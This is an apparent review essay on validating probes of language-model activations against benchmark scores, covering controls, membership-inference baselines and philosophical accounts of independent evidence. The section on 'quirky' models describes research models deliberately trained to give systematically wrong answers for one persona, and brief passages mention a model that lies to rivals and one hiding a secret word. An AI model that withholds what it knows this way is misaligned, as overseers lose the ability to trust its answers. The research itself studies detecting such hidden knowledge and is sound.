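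The gap was larger when the task was to find which other word each word depends on grammatically, which requires more information from the rest of the sentence. A simple probe was right 89.7% of the time on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained layers.

Beating an untrained network shows only that training contributed something useful. A measure that tracked only fame would easily pass this test, since an untrained network has no information about whether Einstein is more famous than a minor footballer. A measure that tracked only topic would also pass if training makes it easier to detect that two questions are about the same subject.

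### Text-only baselines

Research on membership inference, which tries to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, shows how much a text-only baseline can reveal. Membership inference matters for benchmarks because a model can score well on items it saw in training without having the capability they are meant to measure. To test a detection method, researchers usually collect texts the model has probably seen and texts it probably hasn't.

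*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) presents classifiers that never query the model. These blind classifiers beat the best published result on all eight datasets tested. Five of the datasets are below.

| Dataset | Metric | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Seen texts detected, at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
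| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| LAION-MI | Seen texts detected, at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Seen texts detected, at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA takes its seen texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later detects 52.3% of the seen texts. Narrowing the gap between the dates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February 2023 to contain "GPT-4" or a template name from a conference with a March deadline.

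LAION-MI uses English translations of the foreign captions and keeps only a subset that was hard for a classifier to separate on average. Unusual captions were still identifiable, for instance by leftover Russian letters.

Das and colleagues conclude that results on these datasets are not evidence that a method detects training data, but they don't prove that the published methods extract nothing from the model. The blind classifiers learned from labelled examples, while many of the published methods apply a fixed formula. On BookMIA, the blind classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test sets, below the best published result of 0.880.

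When a probe beats a text-only baseline, the information it uses is easier to extract from the model's activations than from the baseline's features, but the text may still contain that information. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a model computes its activations from the text, and that two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The same applies to predicting a model's success, since a text classifier that contained a copy of the model could do whatever the probe does.

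Even that comparison depends on how easily each classifier learns. One test compared BERT, whose vectors reflect the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only 5 of 11 languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags. With limited training data, a probe can do worse on the richer vectors. A probe can also look better than it is because the baseline learned poorly.

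### Matched pairs and held-out errors

With matched pairs, researchers don't have to list every surface feature they want to control for. The two items in each pair differ only in the property of interest, so a probe that detected only the question's topic or difficulty would score at chance.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, apply this to arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. Their program generated 500 problems with worked solutions, and copies with a wrong answer in one step. There were five kinds of error: adding one to the answer, using the wrong operation, confusing units, multiplying the answer by ten, and using 100 − p instead of p in a percentage. For five versions of small Qwen and Llama models, they then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish clean solutions from corrupted ones.

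Goel and colleagues' probes had AUROCs above 0.98. Keeping all versions of a problem together in either the training set or the test set changed the results by at most 0.003. When they trained each probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROCs ranged from 0.916 to 1.00. They take this as evidence that the probe detects errors in general.

The perfect scores are the least informative. The probes scored 1.00 in every model on unit errors and on answers multiplied by ten, but a unit error often multiplies a number by 60, so a probe that learned to flag large numbers from one kind of error could also detect the other. Off-by-one errors are better evidence, with AUROCs from 0.916 to 0.992. Even so, if correct answers tend to be round numbers, a probe could detect these errors because adding one makes the answers less round. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs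 control for the problem but not for every property of the wrong number.

Their appendix suggests that surface cues are strong. A probe on the average of the token embeddings already had an AUROC of about 0.91, even though a token's embedding doesn't depend on the tokens around it. They attribute this to tokens that come after the network has processed the error, but at the embedding layer the network hasn't processed anything. When the probe read only the last token at the same layer, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, and they infer that the signal comes from computation. But if all the prompts end with the same token, the AUROC has to be 0.5. Testing the averaged embeddings on the held-out kinds of error would show how much of the transfer comes from the numbers themselves.

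Even a probe that detected errors perfectly might not predict behaviour. On solutions with an injected error, the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. There can't have been many such cases, because every model had 86 solutions in each of three conditions, and most of the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without an error. With 10 such cases among 86 solutions, an uninformative probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.10. But all five AUROCs are close to 0.5, so a strong relationship seems unlikely.

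Turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode left the probe's AUROC almost unchanged, while accuracy on problems with an injected error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. A length limit may have caused this apparent separation between internal and behavioural measures by cutting off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer, since its responses in this mode averaged only about 90 tokens.

### Changing the activations

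A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. To test this, researchers add the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes, or remove the activations' component along that direction, and check whether the answers change. Any large disturbance can affect the answers, so they need to compare the effect with that of equally large changes along random directions.

If moving a model's activations along the probe's direction changes its answers more than moving them along random directions does, the model probably uses something along that direction, but this could still be the artifact. A familiarity probe would pass this test, for example, since moving Gemma-4-12B's activations along a familiarity direction changed how often it refused to answer. The intervention is more informative on items where the artifact and the capability predict different answers.

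If an intervention doesn't change the model's answers, the model may still use the information in another form. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that deleting the part of a property that a linear probe can read can leave a model's behaviour largely intact. In the game with allies and rivals, adding the truth direction turned almost none of the lies into truthful answers. This is evidence against a simple causal role for the direction, but not against the model using the true value.

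Goel and colleagues tried a weaker intervention, changing the text whenever the probe detected an error. In one version, the model rewrote the previous step. The probe then detected errors in 32% to 39% of cases instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy barely improved. For Qwen2.5-3B, rewriting corrected 21 of 65 answers and spoiled 16. They interpret this as evidence that the direction isn't necessarily what causes wrong answers. The rewritten step could also have been wrong in a new way, since these models fail most of the problems.

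In another version, the model wrote several candidates for the next step and kept the one with the lowest error reading. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can read the signal, and they leave direct changes to the activations for future work.

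### Models with known hidden knowledge

Researchers rarely know what a model knows, so they can't tell whether a probe has found hidden knowledge or made a mistake. One solution is to train a model to know one thing and say another. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but make systematic errors when it contains Bob.

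In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given 34 + 25 = 69, the model should say "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Another set asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not". Such words are one of the annotation artifacts Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018, so the training deliberately makes the model follow an artifact for Bob and the truth for Alice.

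The hardest test trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues scored it by how much of the gap between two reference probes it closed:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts (0.53), and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.87). The best method recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. On questions no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. A probe that only predicted what the model was about to say would have recovered almost none of the gap.

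The average includes some poor results. On science questions, the same method recovered only 40% of the gap between floor and ceiling. On questions about capitals the score was negative, but the floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93, so there was hardly any gap to recover. Probes worked best in the middle layers and transferred less predictably in later ones. Even some probes with random weights separated Bob's true and false statements reasonably well once the researchers had used Alice's questions to decide which end of the scale meant "true". One good transfer result is therefore weak evidence unless the trained probe clearly outperforms random ones.

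These experiments measure how often a probe detects knowledge that a model has, but not how often it gives a false positive, because all of the models were trained on the correct answers. To measure false positives, researchers would also need models that never learned the material. Fine-tuning on two named characters may also store the truth more neatly than ordinary training does.

Quirky models are still used, for instance as one of the test sets in *MechELK* (2026). *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites them as background to another approach, which trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what it knows. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so a method can't find it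 by copying the text. Methods that read the model's internals and methods that used only its outputs both recovered the word. Because the researchers knew the word, they could have noticed if both kinds of method had agreed on a wrong one.

### When the control goes wrong

If a model saw some of a benchmark's items in training, it may answer them from memory. Its activations may also encode that the items are familiar, so a probe's score and the benchmark score can rise together even if the model lacks the capability. Braun tried to build a probe that detects such items, and his single-author preprint mostly describes how the controls failed.

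Training a probe to recognise items the model has seen also requires items the model has not seen. Braun requires the two sets to be exchangeable, meaning that someone who read only the text of an item could do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. The surest way is to split the items at random before training the model, then train it on only one half. Otherwise, researchers can commission new items that match the old ones, such as GSM1k, a set of 1,000 problems that mirrors GSM8K. They can also use a held-out part of the training corpus. Most benchmarks have no such comparison set.

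A text-only classifier can check the requirement. On WikiMIA it was right 86% of the time, so Braun drew no conclusion from that dataset. On two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus with a held-out portion, it was right 49% to 52% of the time.

He also requires the probe to read activations before the answer appears, because activations from a text that includes the correct answer can reflect how well the model predicted it. Suppose a model gets 80% of the seen items right and 60% of the unseen ones. A probe that detected only whether the model got each item right would separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.60. This result could be mistaken for evidence of memorisation, though it would reflect only the 20-point accuracy gap that the probe was supposed to explain.

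Reading activations earlier reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. The trivia probe read activations at the end of the question and still predicted the model's success with an AUROC of about 0.8. A probe for seen items could use the same signal, so its output could merely reflect the accuracy gap even before the model starts its answer.

Subtracting a text-only baseline was the more surprising failure. Braun simulated activations for two sets of items that differed on the surface but not in whether the model had seen them. He took the probe's accuracy at its best layer, subtracted the accuracy of a classifier using only surface features, and tested whether the difference was larger than expected by chance. A valid test should give false positives about 5% of the time.

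| Number of control features | Baseline's accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 0.03 |
| 400 | 60.9% | 0.53 |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 0.99 |

Adding text features made the baseline classifier less accurate, because it had to find the useful ones with the same number of items. Subtracting its accuracy from the other classifier's then left a larger excess, which looked like memorisation. The significance test compared this excess with results for shuffled labels, but shuffling brings both classifiers down to about 50%, which hides the difference in how well they learn. Adding thousands of text features to be thorough would therefore have made the control less reliable.

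Braun compared layers with one another, which cancels out the text baseline because it is the same for every layer. But surface differences can be easier to read at some layers than at others, so he split the unseen items into two groups with different surface features, measured how well a probe separated these groups at each layer, and subtracted the resulting profile.

He tested the method on language models of 1.4 billion parameters that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random part of PIQA, a common-sense benchmark. One of four tests gave a significant result (p = 0.0075), for a model trained on the items 7 times. The matching test for 50 repetitions gave p = 0.21, even though more repetition should leave a stronger trace.

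The significant result depended on the profile Braun had subtracted, which was an estimate from a random split. Over eight repeats of the split, the estimate varied 1.31 times as much as the shuffled results did. The two sources of variation are independent, so their combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times that of the shuffled results alone, which puts the result about 1.5 standard deviations from zero instead of 2.43. Braun's own calculation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and he drew no conclusion from the result. It is still unknown whether models have a readable signal of familiarity with particular items.

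### The controls compared

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe memorised inputs, or test items leaked into training | Cues in the real labels, such as topic |
| Untrained network | The probe needs nothing the model learned | Other things the model learned, such as who is famous |
| Text-only baseline | Surface features are enough | Whether a better text classifier would match the probe |
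| Matched pairs with one kind of error held out | The probe detects topic, difficulty or one kind of error | Traces that the edits leave in the text |
| Changing the activations | The model doesn't use what the probe reads | Whether what it uses is the capability or an artifact |
| Models with known hidden knowledge | The probe repeats the model's answer | False positives, and models with ordinary training |
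| Exchangeable sets, read before the answer | Seen and unseen items differ as texts, or the probe restates the accuracy gap | Signs of coming success in the activations for the question |

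## When are two methods independent enough for their agreement to count?

Controls can rule out a particular artifact as the reason a probe and a benchmark agree, but researchers still have to decide how different the two methods must be before their agreement counts as evidence. Philosophers of science have debated this under the names "robustness" and "triangulation", and their answers lead to different conclusions about whether probes and benchmarks are independent enough.

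### Different materials and assumptions

On the simplest account, two methods are independent if they rely on different materials, physical processes or theories. A light microscope and an electron microscope work by different physics, so a structure that appears in both is probably real. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) calls this ontic independence. A probe and a benchmark seem to have it, since a probe uses vectors of numbers and a benchmark uses written answers.

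Methods that look different can share a step. In 1960, the biologist Fitz-James reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which he had seen with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think it was an artifact, and all his observations relied on the same technique for preparing samples. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can turn one type of bacterium into another, including its chemical composition and molecular weight. All six came from the same purified material, and critics objected that it might contain up to 5% undetected protein. Six tests of the same material couldn't answer that objection, although the conclusion turned out to be right.

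The questions, answer key and grader that a probe and a benchmark share are the equivalent of the prepared sample.

Removing every shared step still doesn't guarantee that agreement adds support, as Stegenga and Menon show with invented counterexamples. In one, a detective knows that half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, but the two together lower it to 33%. This happens even though the hair test and the blood test have nothing in common, because the La Jolla suspects are less likely than the others to have both traits.

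Something similar could happen with AI models. A high benchmark score and a high probe reading might each be more common among models that have a capability, but finding both together might be most common among models that trained on the test items. Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived and don't claim that such cases are frequent. They show only that using different materials isn't enough to make two methods' agreement count.

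### Independence once the truth is known

The earlier calculations with likelihood ratios assumed conditional independence, which rules out such cases. Stegenga and Menon prove that if two results each support a hypothesis, and are independent both when it is true and when it is false, then together they support it more than either does alone. The gain may be small, and to apply the proof, researchers have to know how the two results are related when the hypothesis is false, which they often don't.

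Two methods can be independent enough even if they share assumptions that nobody doubts. For example, a probe and a benchmark both depend on the computer doing its arithmetic correctly, but this is no reason to distrust their agreement.

According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, conditional independence depends on whether the two methods' errors have separate causes. Researchers can investigate this by asking what could go wrong with each method and whether the same thing could go wrong with both.

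Whether two methods are independent enough depends on the claim they are used to support. Two kinds of brain scan, fMRI and MEG, are fairly independent evidence that a brain area is active, because fMRI tracks blood oxygen and MEG tracks tiny electric currents. They are much less independent as evidence of what the area does, because both rely on the same assumptions about which mental functions are located where. Similarly, a probe and a benchmark might have mostly separate errors about whether a model will solve a set of logic puzzles. But if certain words in the puzzles give away the answers, both methods might wrongly indicate that the model solves them by reasoning.

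Their main example closely resembles the problem of probes and benchmarks. Economists study generosity with games such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. Purely selfish players would give nothing, but people often share. One explanation is that people have social preferences, meaning that they care about fairness or other people's welfare. But players might also share because they want to look good, because they follow habits from everyday life that don't fit the game, or because they are trying to play the way they think the experiment requires.

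Neuroscientists have scanned people's brains during economic games. In a 2014 review, Fehr and Krajbich noted that social rewards activate circuits that overlap with those for other rewards, and took this as support for real social preferences. But if a player is reacting to some other feature of the experiment, the scan will pick up that reaction too. The brain data and the player's choice would then share an error, even though one is a record of blood flow and the other a sum of money. Similarly, a probe trained on a benchmark's own items can share errors with the benchmark score.

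Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest several ways to make the evidence more independent. Researchers can change the game, ask players about their reasons, or give them a drug that changes their emotional response to unfairness and see whether their choices change. None of these is conclusive, but each makes it less likely that one feature of the experiment explains all the results.

### Is conditional independence too weak or too strong?

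Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks the condition is far too easy to meet. If a claim is true, he argues, the chance that an experiment will detect it doesn't depend on whether an earlier run did. Trivial repetitions would then count as independent, and a scientist could build strong support for a claim by repeating nearly the same experiment many times.

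The argument is weak because repetitions usually share errors. Suppose a model without a capability passes a benchmark because the grader accepts fragments of answers. It will probably pass again for the same reason, so the results aren't independent when the claim is false. Kuorikoski and Marchionni answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that if the repetitions had no errors in common, repeating the method would be the right thing to do. Pollsters do this when they estimate an average from many random samples. Hudson's own diagnosis, that these arguments neglect common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim, is more useful. It is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes independence without checking.

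In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach makes the opposite complaint, that good science often relies on evidence that isn't independent. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water for no obvious reason. He and others later saw the same motion with other pollens, inorganic particles and other liquids. The physicist Jean Perrin cited these results as evidence for Einstein's explanation that invisible molecules were pushing the particles. But the experiments were far from independent. If some vital force in pollen had caused the motion, seeing it in one kind of pollen would have made it more likely in another.

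Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that changing only the pollen is a poor example of using different methods. They also say that results need to be independent only with respect to plausible common causes. For example, every experiment depends on oxygen because scientists have to breathe, but nobody thinks oxygen explains why the results of different experiments agree.

### Ruling out rival explanations

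Schupbach proposes that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. For example, repeating a pollen experiment with inorganic dust can be valuable even if nothing else changes, because the dust shouldn't move if a vital force in the pollen caused its movement.

He later turned this into formal conditions, which *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) sets out. There must be two competing explanations, the favoured one and a rival, that both account for the results so far. The favoured explanation must make it very likely that the new method will give the same result, and the rival must make it very likely that it won't. If these conditions hold and the new method does give the same result, the favoured explanation becomes more probable, though the conditions don't determine by how much.

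Harris accepts this for Brownian motion but not for many comparisons of scientific models, such as climate models that represent clouds in incompatible ways. A prediction's truth isn't enough to explain why two models make it, because the models must also be reliable on that point. If the difference in how they represent clouds matters, at most one can be reliable for the right reasons, so the reliability of both can't explain their agreement. If the difference doesn't matter, they would have agreed anyway, and no rival explanation predicts that they would disagree.

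She compares these situations to two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In one room, only one person saw the crime, but nobody knows who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, their agreement is good evidence because the real witness is among them. In the other room, everyone has promised to give the same answer whether or not they saw anything, so questioning a second person adds no evidence.

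Her objection doesn't rule out Schupbach's approach for probes and benchmarks, because both can be accurate. But a probe can resemble the room where everyone gives the same answer, as may have happened with the knowledge probe that almost always matched Qwen's choices on ARC-Challenge.

Her point about reliability also applies. A capability doesn't explain a positive probe reading unless the probe can detect that capability, so agreement supports the joint claim that the model has the capability and the probe can detect it. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, the more researchers already know about the reliability of their methods, the more agreement supports the result itself. They also warn against using agreement to show that a method is reliable and then using that reliability to support the result. A researcher would make this mistake by validating a probe by its agreement with a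 benchmark and then citing the probe to confirm the benchmark score.

### What if nobody knows which method works?

*Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) defends using several methods even if most of them are bad. Its example is the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated household incomes in Philadelphia in the 1890s. He had four doubtful methods, including asking families directly and judging by the look of their homes, and based each estimate on at least three of them.

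Suppose there are three methods and four possible answers. One method is always right and the other two guess at random, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing a method at random gives the right answer half the time. Taking the most common answer and breaking ties at random is right 9 times out of 16. Heesen and colleagues prove that taking the most common answer does at least as well as choosing a method at random, for any number of methods and answers.

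This result assumes that the methods produce their answers independently, though not that every method is reliable. If the two guessers in the example always gave the same answer, they would outvote the good method whenever they were wrong, and the majority would be right only a quarter of the time. Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. Their theorem also guarantees a strict improvement only when there are at least three methods. With one perfect method and one guesser, both strategies are right five times out of eight, so a researcher who has only one probe and one benchmark is not guaranteed any improvement.

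### A working test

These accounts suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether the two measures would have disagreed if a given rival explanation were true. If so, their agreement is evidence against that explanation. If they would have agreed anyway, their agreement gives no reason to favour the capability over that explanation, however different the methods look.

Suppose a probe and a benchmark agree on one dataset, and a researcher considers three explanations for the agreement. The researcher then tests both on a new dataset, and they agree again.

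| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of agreement on the new dataset | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Cues in the old dataset | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Fame of the subjects | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

The new dataset almost rules out the old dataset's cues as the explanation. But fame becomes more probable along with the capability, because both predicted the new agreement equally well, so the capability is still only twice as probable as fame. More datasets of this kind would not change that ratio, so they could never raise the probability of the capability above two thirds. Only a test on which fame and the capability predict different results could do that.

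### The test applied to the trivia probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, trained a probe on TriviaQA. The claim to test is that the model's activations, before it answers, show whether it can recall the specific fact the question asks for.

| Rival explanation | What we would expect if it were the whole explanation | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised its training questions | Chance performance on other questions | It predicted success on held-out questions | Excluded |
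| The researchers picked a lucky layer | Chance performance on questions they hadn't used to pick it | It predicted success on those questions | Excluded |
| Cues specific to TriviaQA | Chance performance on birth years and cities | It predicted success on both, in all six models | Excluded on the new datasets, but not on TriviaQA |
| Wording in general | A text classifier does as well | The probe did better on both new datasets, but the classifier had trained only on trivia | Weakened |
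| Grading errors | Worse performance where answers are easy to grade | It still worked on birth years, which are easier to grade than names or phrases | Weakened |
| Difficulty that many models share | Another model's activations predict success as well | This experiment didn't include that comparison | Untouched |
| Fame | Success on people and cities, failure on GSM8K | Both happened | Untouched |

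The probes also predicted success on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", which aren't about anyone famous, so they can't be detecting only the fame of people and places. They may still be responding to anything familiar, since small sums are presumably common in training text.

The agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that the activations contain information, not specific to TriviaQA, about the model's chance of success. It is much weaker evidence that the activations show which facts the model knows about a given person.

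A researcher could test whether fame explains the agreement between a probe and a model's answers by asking the model several questions about each person, such as their birth year, birthplace and university. The person's fame stays the same across the questions, so a probe that only combined fame with the average difficulty of each type of question would rank the questions in the same order for everyone. If fame were the explanation, the probe's predictions would not match the answers when the model gets an actor's university right but the birth year wrong, even though birth years are usually easier for it.

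A researcher could also change familiarity directly, as the drug experiments change emotion, by training the model further on texts that mention obscure people many times but never give their birth years. If the probe's readings on the birth-year questions then rose while the answers stayed wrong, the probe would be responding to familiarity. Kuorikoski and Marchionni describe a similar step in the history of fMRI. Researchers came to trust fMRI after an experiment in which direct electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain reliably produced corresponding images, although the theory behind the signal was still incomplete.

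### Can two measures of the same model be independent?

A model computes its outputs from its activations, so a probe and a benchmark can never be completely separate. But their common origin matters only to the extent that it makes their errors coincide. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) describes a similar problem in the search for the top quark, a subatomic particle for which physicists announced evidence in 1994. They used three algorithms to recognise traces of bottom quarks, which top quarks produce when they decay, and all three relied on data from the same detector.

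When the main algorithm picked out a simulated top-quark event, at least one of the other two did too about 75% of the time. When it made a mistake in a control sample, at least one of the others made the same mistake only about 20% of the time. Agreement was therefore nearly four times as common for real traces as for mistakes. In the actual data, the main algorithm found six candidate events, five of which at least one other algorithm also picked out. If all six had been mistakes, the physicists would have expected about one match.

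The physicists could make this argument because they had measured how often the algorithms agreed by mistake. Staley calls this discriminant validation, a term he takes from Campbell and Fiske. It means checking that methods don't agree when what they are meant to detect is absent. He imagines a second particle detector so noisy that it gives a signal half the time when there is no particle. Its agreement with the first detector would provide no evidence about whether the first one works.

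For AI, the equivalent is to apply the probe and the benchmark to models that lack the capability, or to facts that a model can't have learned. *LUMOS* came close to the second test with its current-events questions, on which the two measures agreed about facts that the models can't have stored.

Staley also distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well a claim about the evidence would hold up if one of its assumptions were false. A second method can be a back-up even if it adds little strength, but only against problems it doesn't share. The trivia probe can't guard against a wrong answer key, because it was trained on grades based on that key. It could be a back-up if a length limit later cut off the model's answers, provided the answers in the probe's training data were complete.

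### Can a control remove the capability itself?

Fame affects how much a model learns about a person, so comparing only equally famous people might remove most of the variation in knowledge. A valid probe could then do badly because little variation would be left to predict.

Under Schupbach's conditions, a good test needs the rival explanation to predict disagreement and the capability to predict agreement. A control that is too strict fails the second condition. Passing it can still be strong evidence, even when failing it is weak evidence. Suppose that in a tightly matched set of questions, the two measures would agree with probability 0.3 if the capability were real and 0.05 if fame explained everything. Agreement would then favour the capability by a factor of 6, while disagreement would favour fame by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4.

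Researchers should check whether the behavioural measure still varies with the control in place before drawing conclusions from a failure. For Brzezinka's famous athletes, the comparison makes sense for the largest model, which passed on some and failed on others, but not for the smallest, which never passed the strict grader.

The control isn't needed at all when the claim is only that a model can recall facts about well-known people.

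### What about rivals that nobody has thought of?

No list of rival explanations is complete. Schupbach acknowledges this as a gap in Paul Horwich's earlier theory, which he builds on and which assumes that the listed hypotheses cover every possibility. The mesosome shows that the worry is realistic. Biochemists were still trying to work out its function in the 1970s, and new ways of preparing bacteria helped convince most scientists that it was an artifact.

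One partial answer is to use methods that differ in many ways at once. Replacing the questions, the grader and the source of the labels together protects against mistakes that nobody has identified, as long as they are in something that was replaced. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare this strategy with changing one feature at a time, and point out that the latter is better for locating the source of the error when results stop agreeing. A researcher could start with a broad change and, if the agreement disappears, restore the original features one by one.

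Testing both measures on a model that lacks the capability can also reveal an artifact, even if no one knows what the artifact is. If both measures are positive, something other than the capability must be responsible. But this only detects artifacts that are present in that model, and a small model that lacks the capability may also be too weak to pick up cues that a larger model would use.

Some probability always remains for unknown rival explanations, which limits how confident anyone should be. This is true of every measurement, not only probes. This uncertainty is a reason to report which rival explanations a study has excluded, rather than only that two independent methods agreed.

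### What disagreement can show

When the two measures disagree, researchers who know how reliable each one is may be able to tell which to trust. Kuorikoski and Marchionni say that if there is no principled way to weigh conflicting results, the rational response is to suspend judgement for now. For most probes, nobody knows the error rates well enough to weigh the results, so a single disagreement rarely settles whether a model has a capability, though it can still help researchers decide what to test next.

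| Result | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe positive, answers wrong | The model has information that it doesn't express | Change the prompt or let the model write out its working |
| Probe positive, answers wrong | The probe learned regularities of the benchmark | Train a text-only baseline on the same items |
| Probe positive, answers wrong | The grader or the answer key is wrong | Have experts check the rejected answers |
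| Probe negative, answers right | The model guessed or used a cue | Write new open-ended items without the cue |
| Probe negative, answers right | The probe can't read how the model represents the information | Train a different kind of probe, or train it on the new data |

People often prefer to explain disagreement by hidden knowledge because that is the most interesting explanation, but it needs the same scrutiny as a claim based on agreement. The probes that outperformed the model on BBQ, for example, may have learned only the benchmark's regularities. A negative probe result is just as ambiguous. In the game with allies and rivals, a probe could fail on a new version of the task even though newly trained probes could still detect the truth.

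Two good measures should sometimes disagree. For instance, a probe that tracks the truth should disagree with the wrong answers that quirky models give when the prompt mentions Bob. Researchers can create such cases by including items on which an artifact and the capability predict different results.

Researchers should also decide before running the experiment which results would count against the capability. Otherwise they can too easily attribute a positive probe result to hidden knowledge when the model answers wrongly, and blame the probe for a negative result when the model answers correctly. If neither result could have counted against the capability, agreement between the two measures is a weak test of it.
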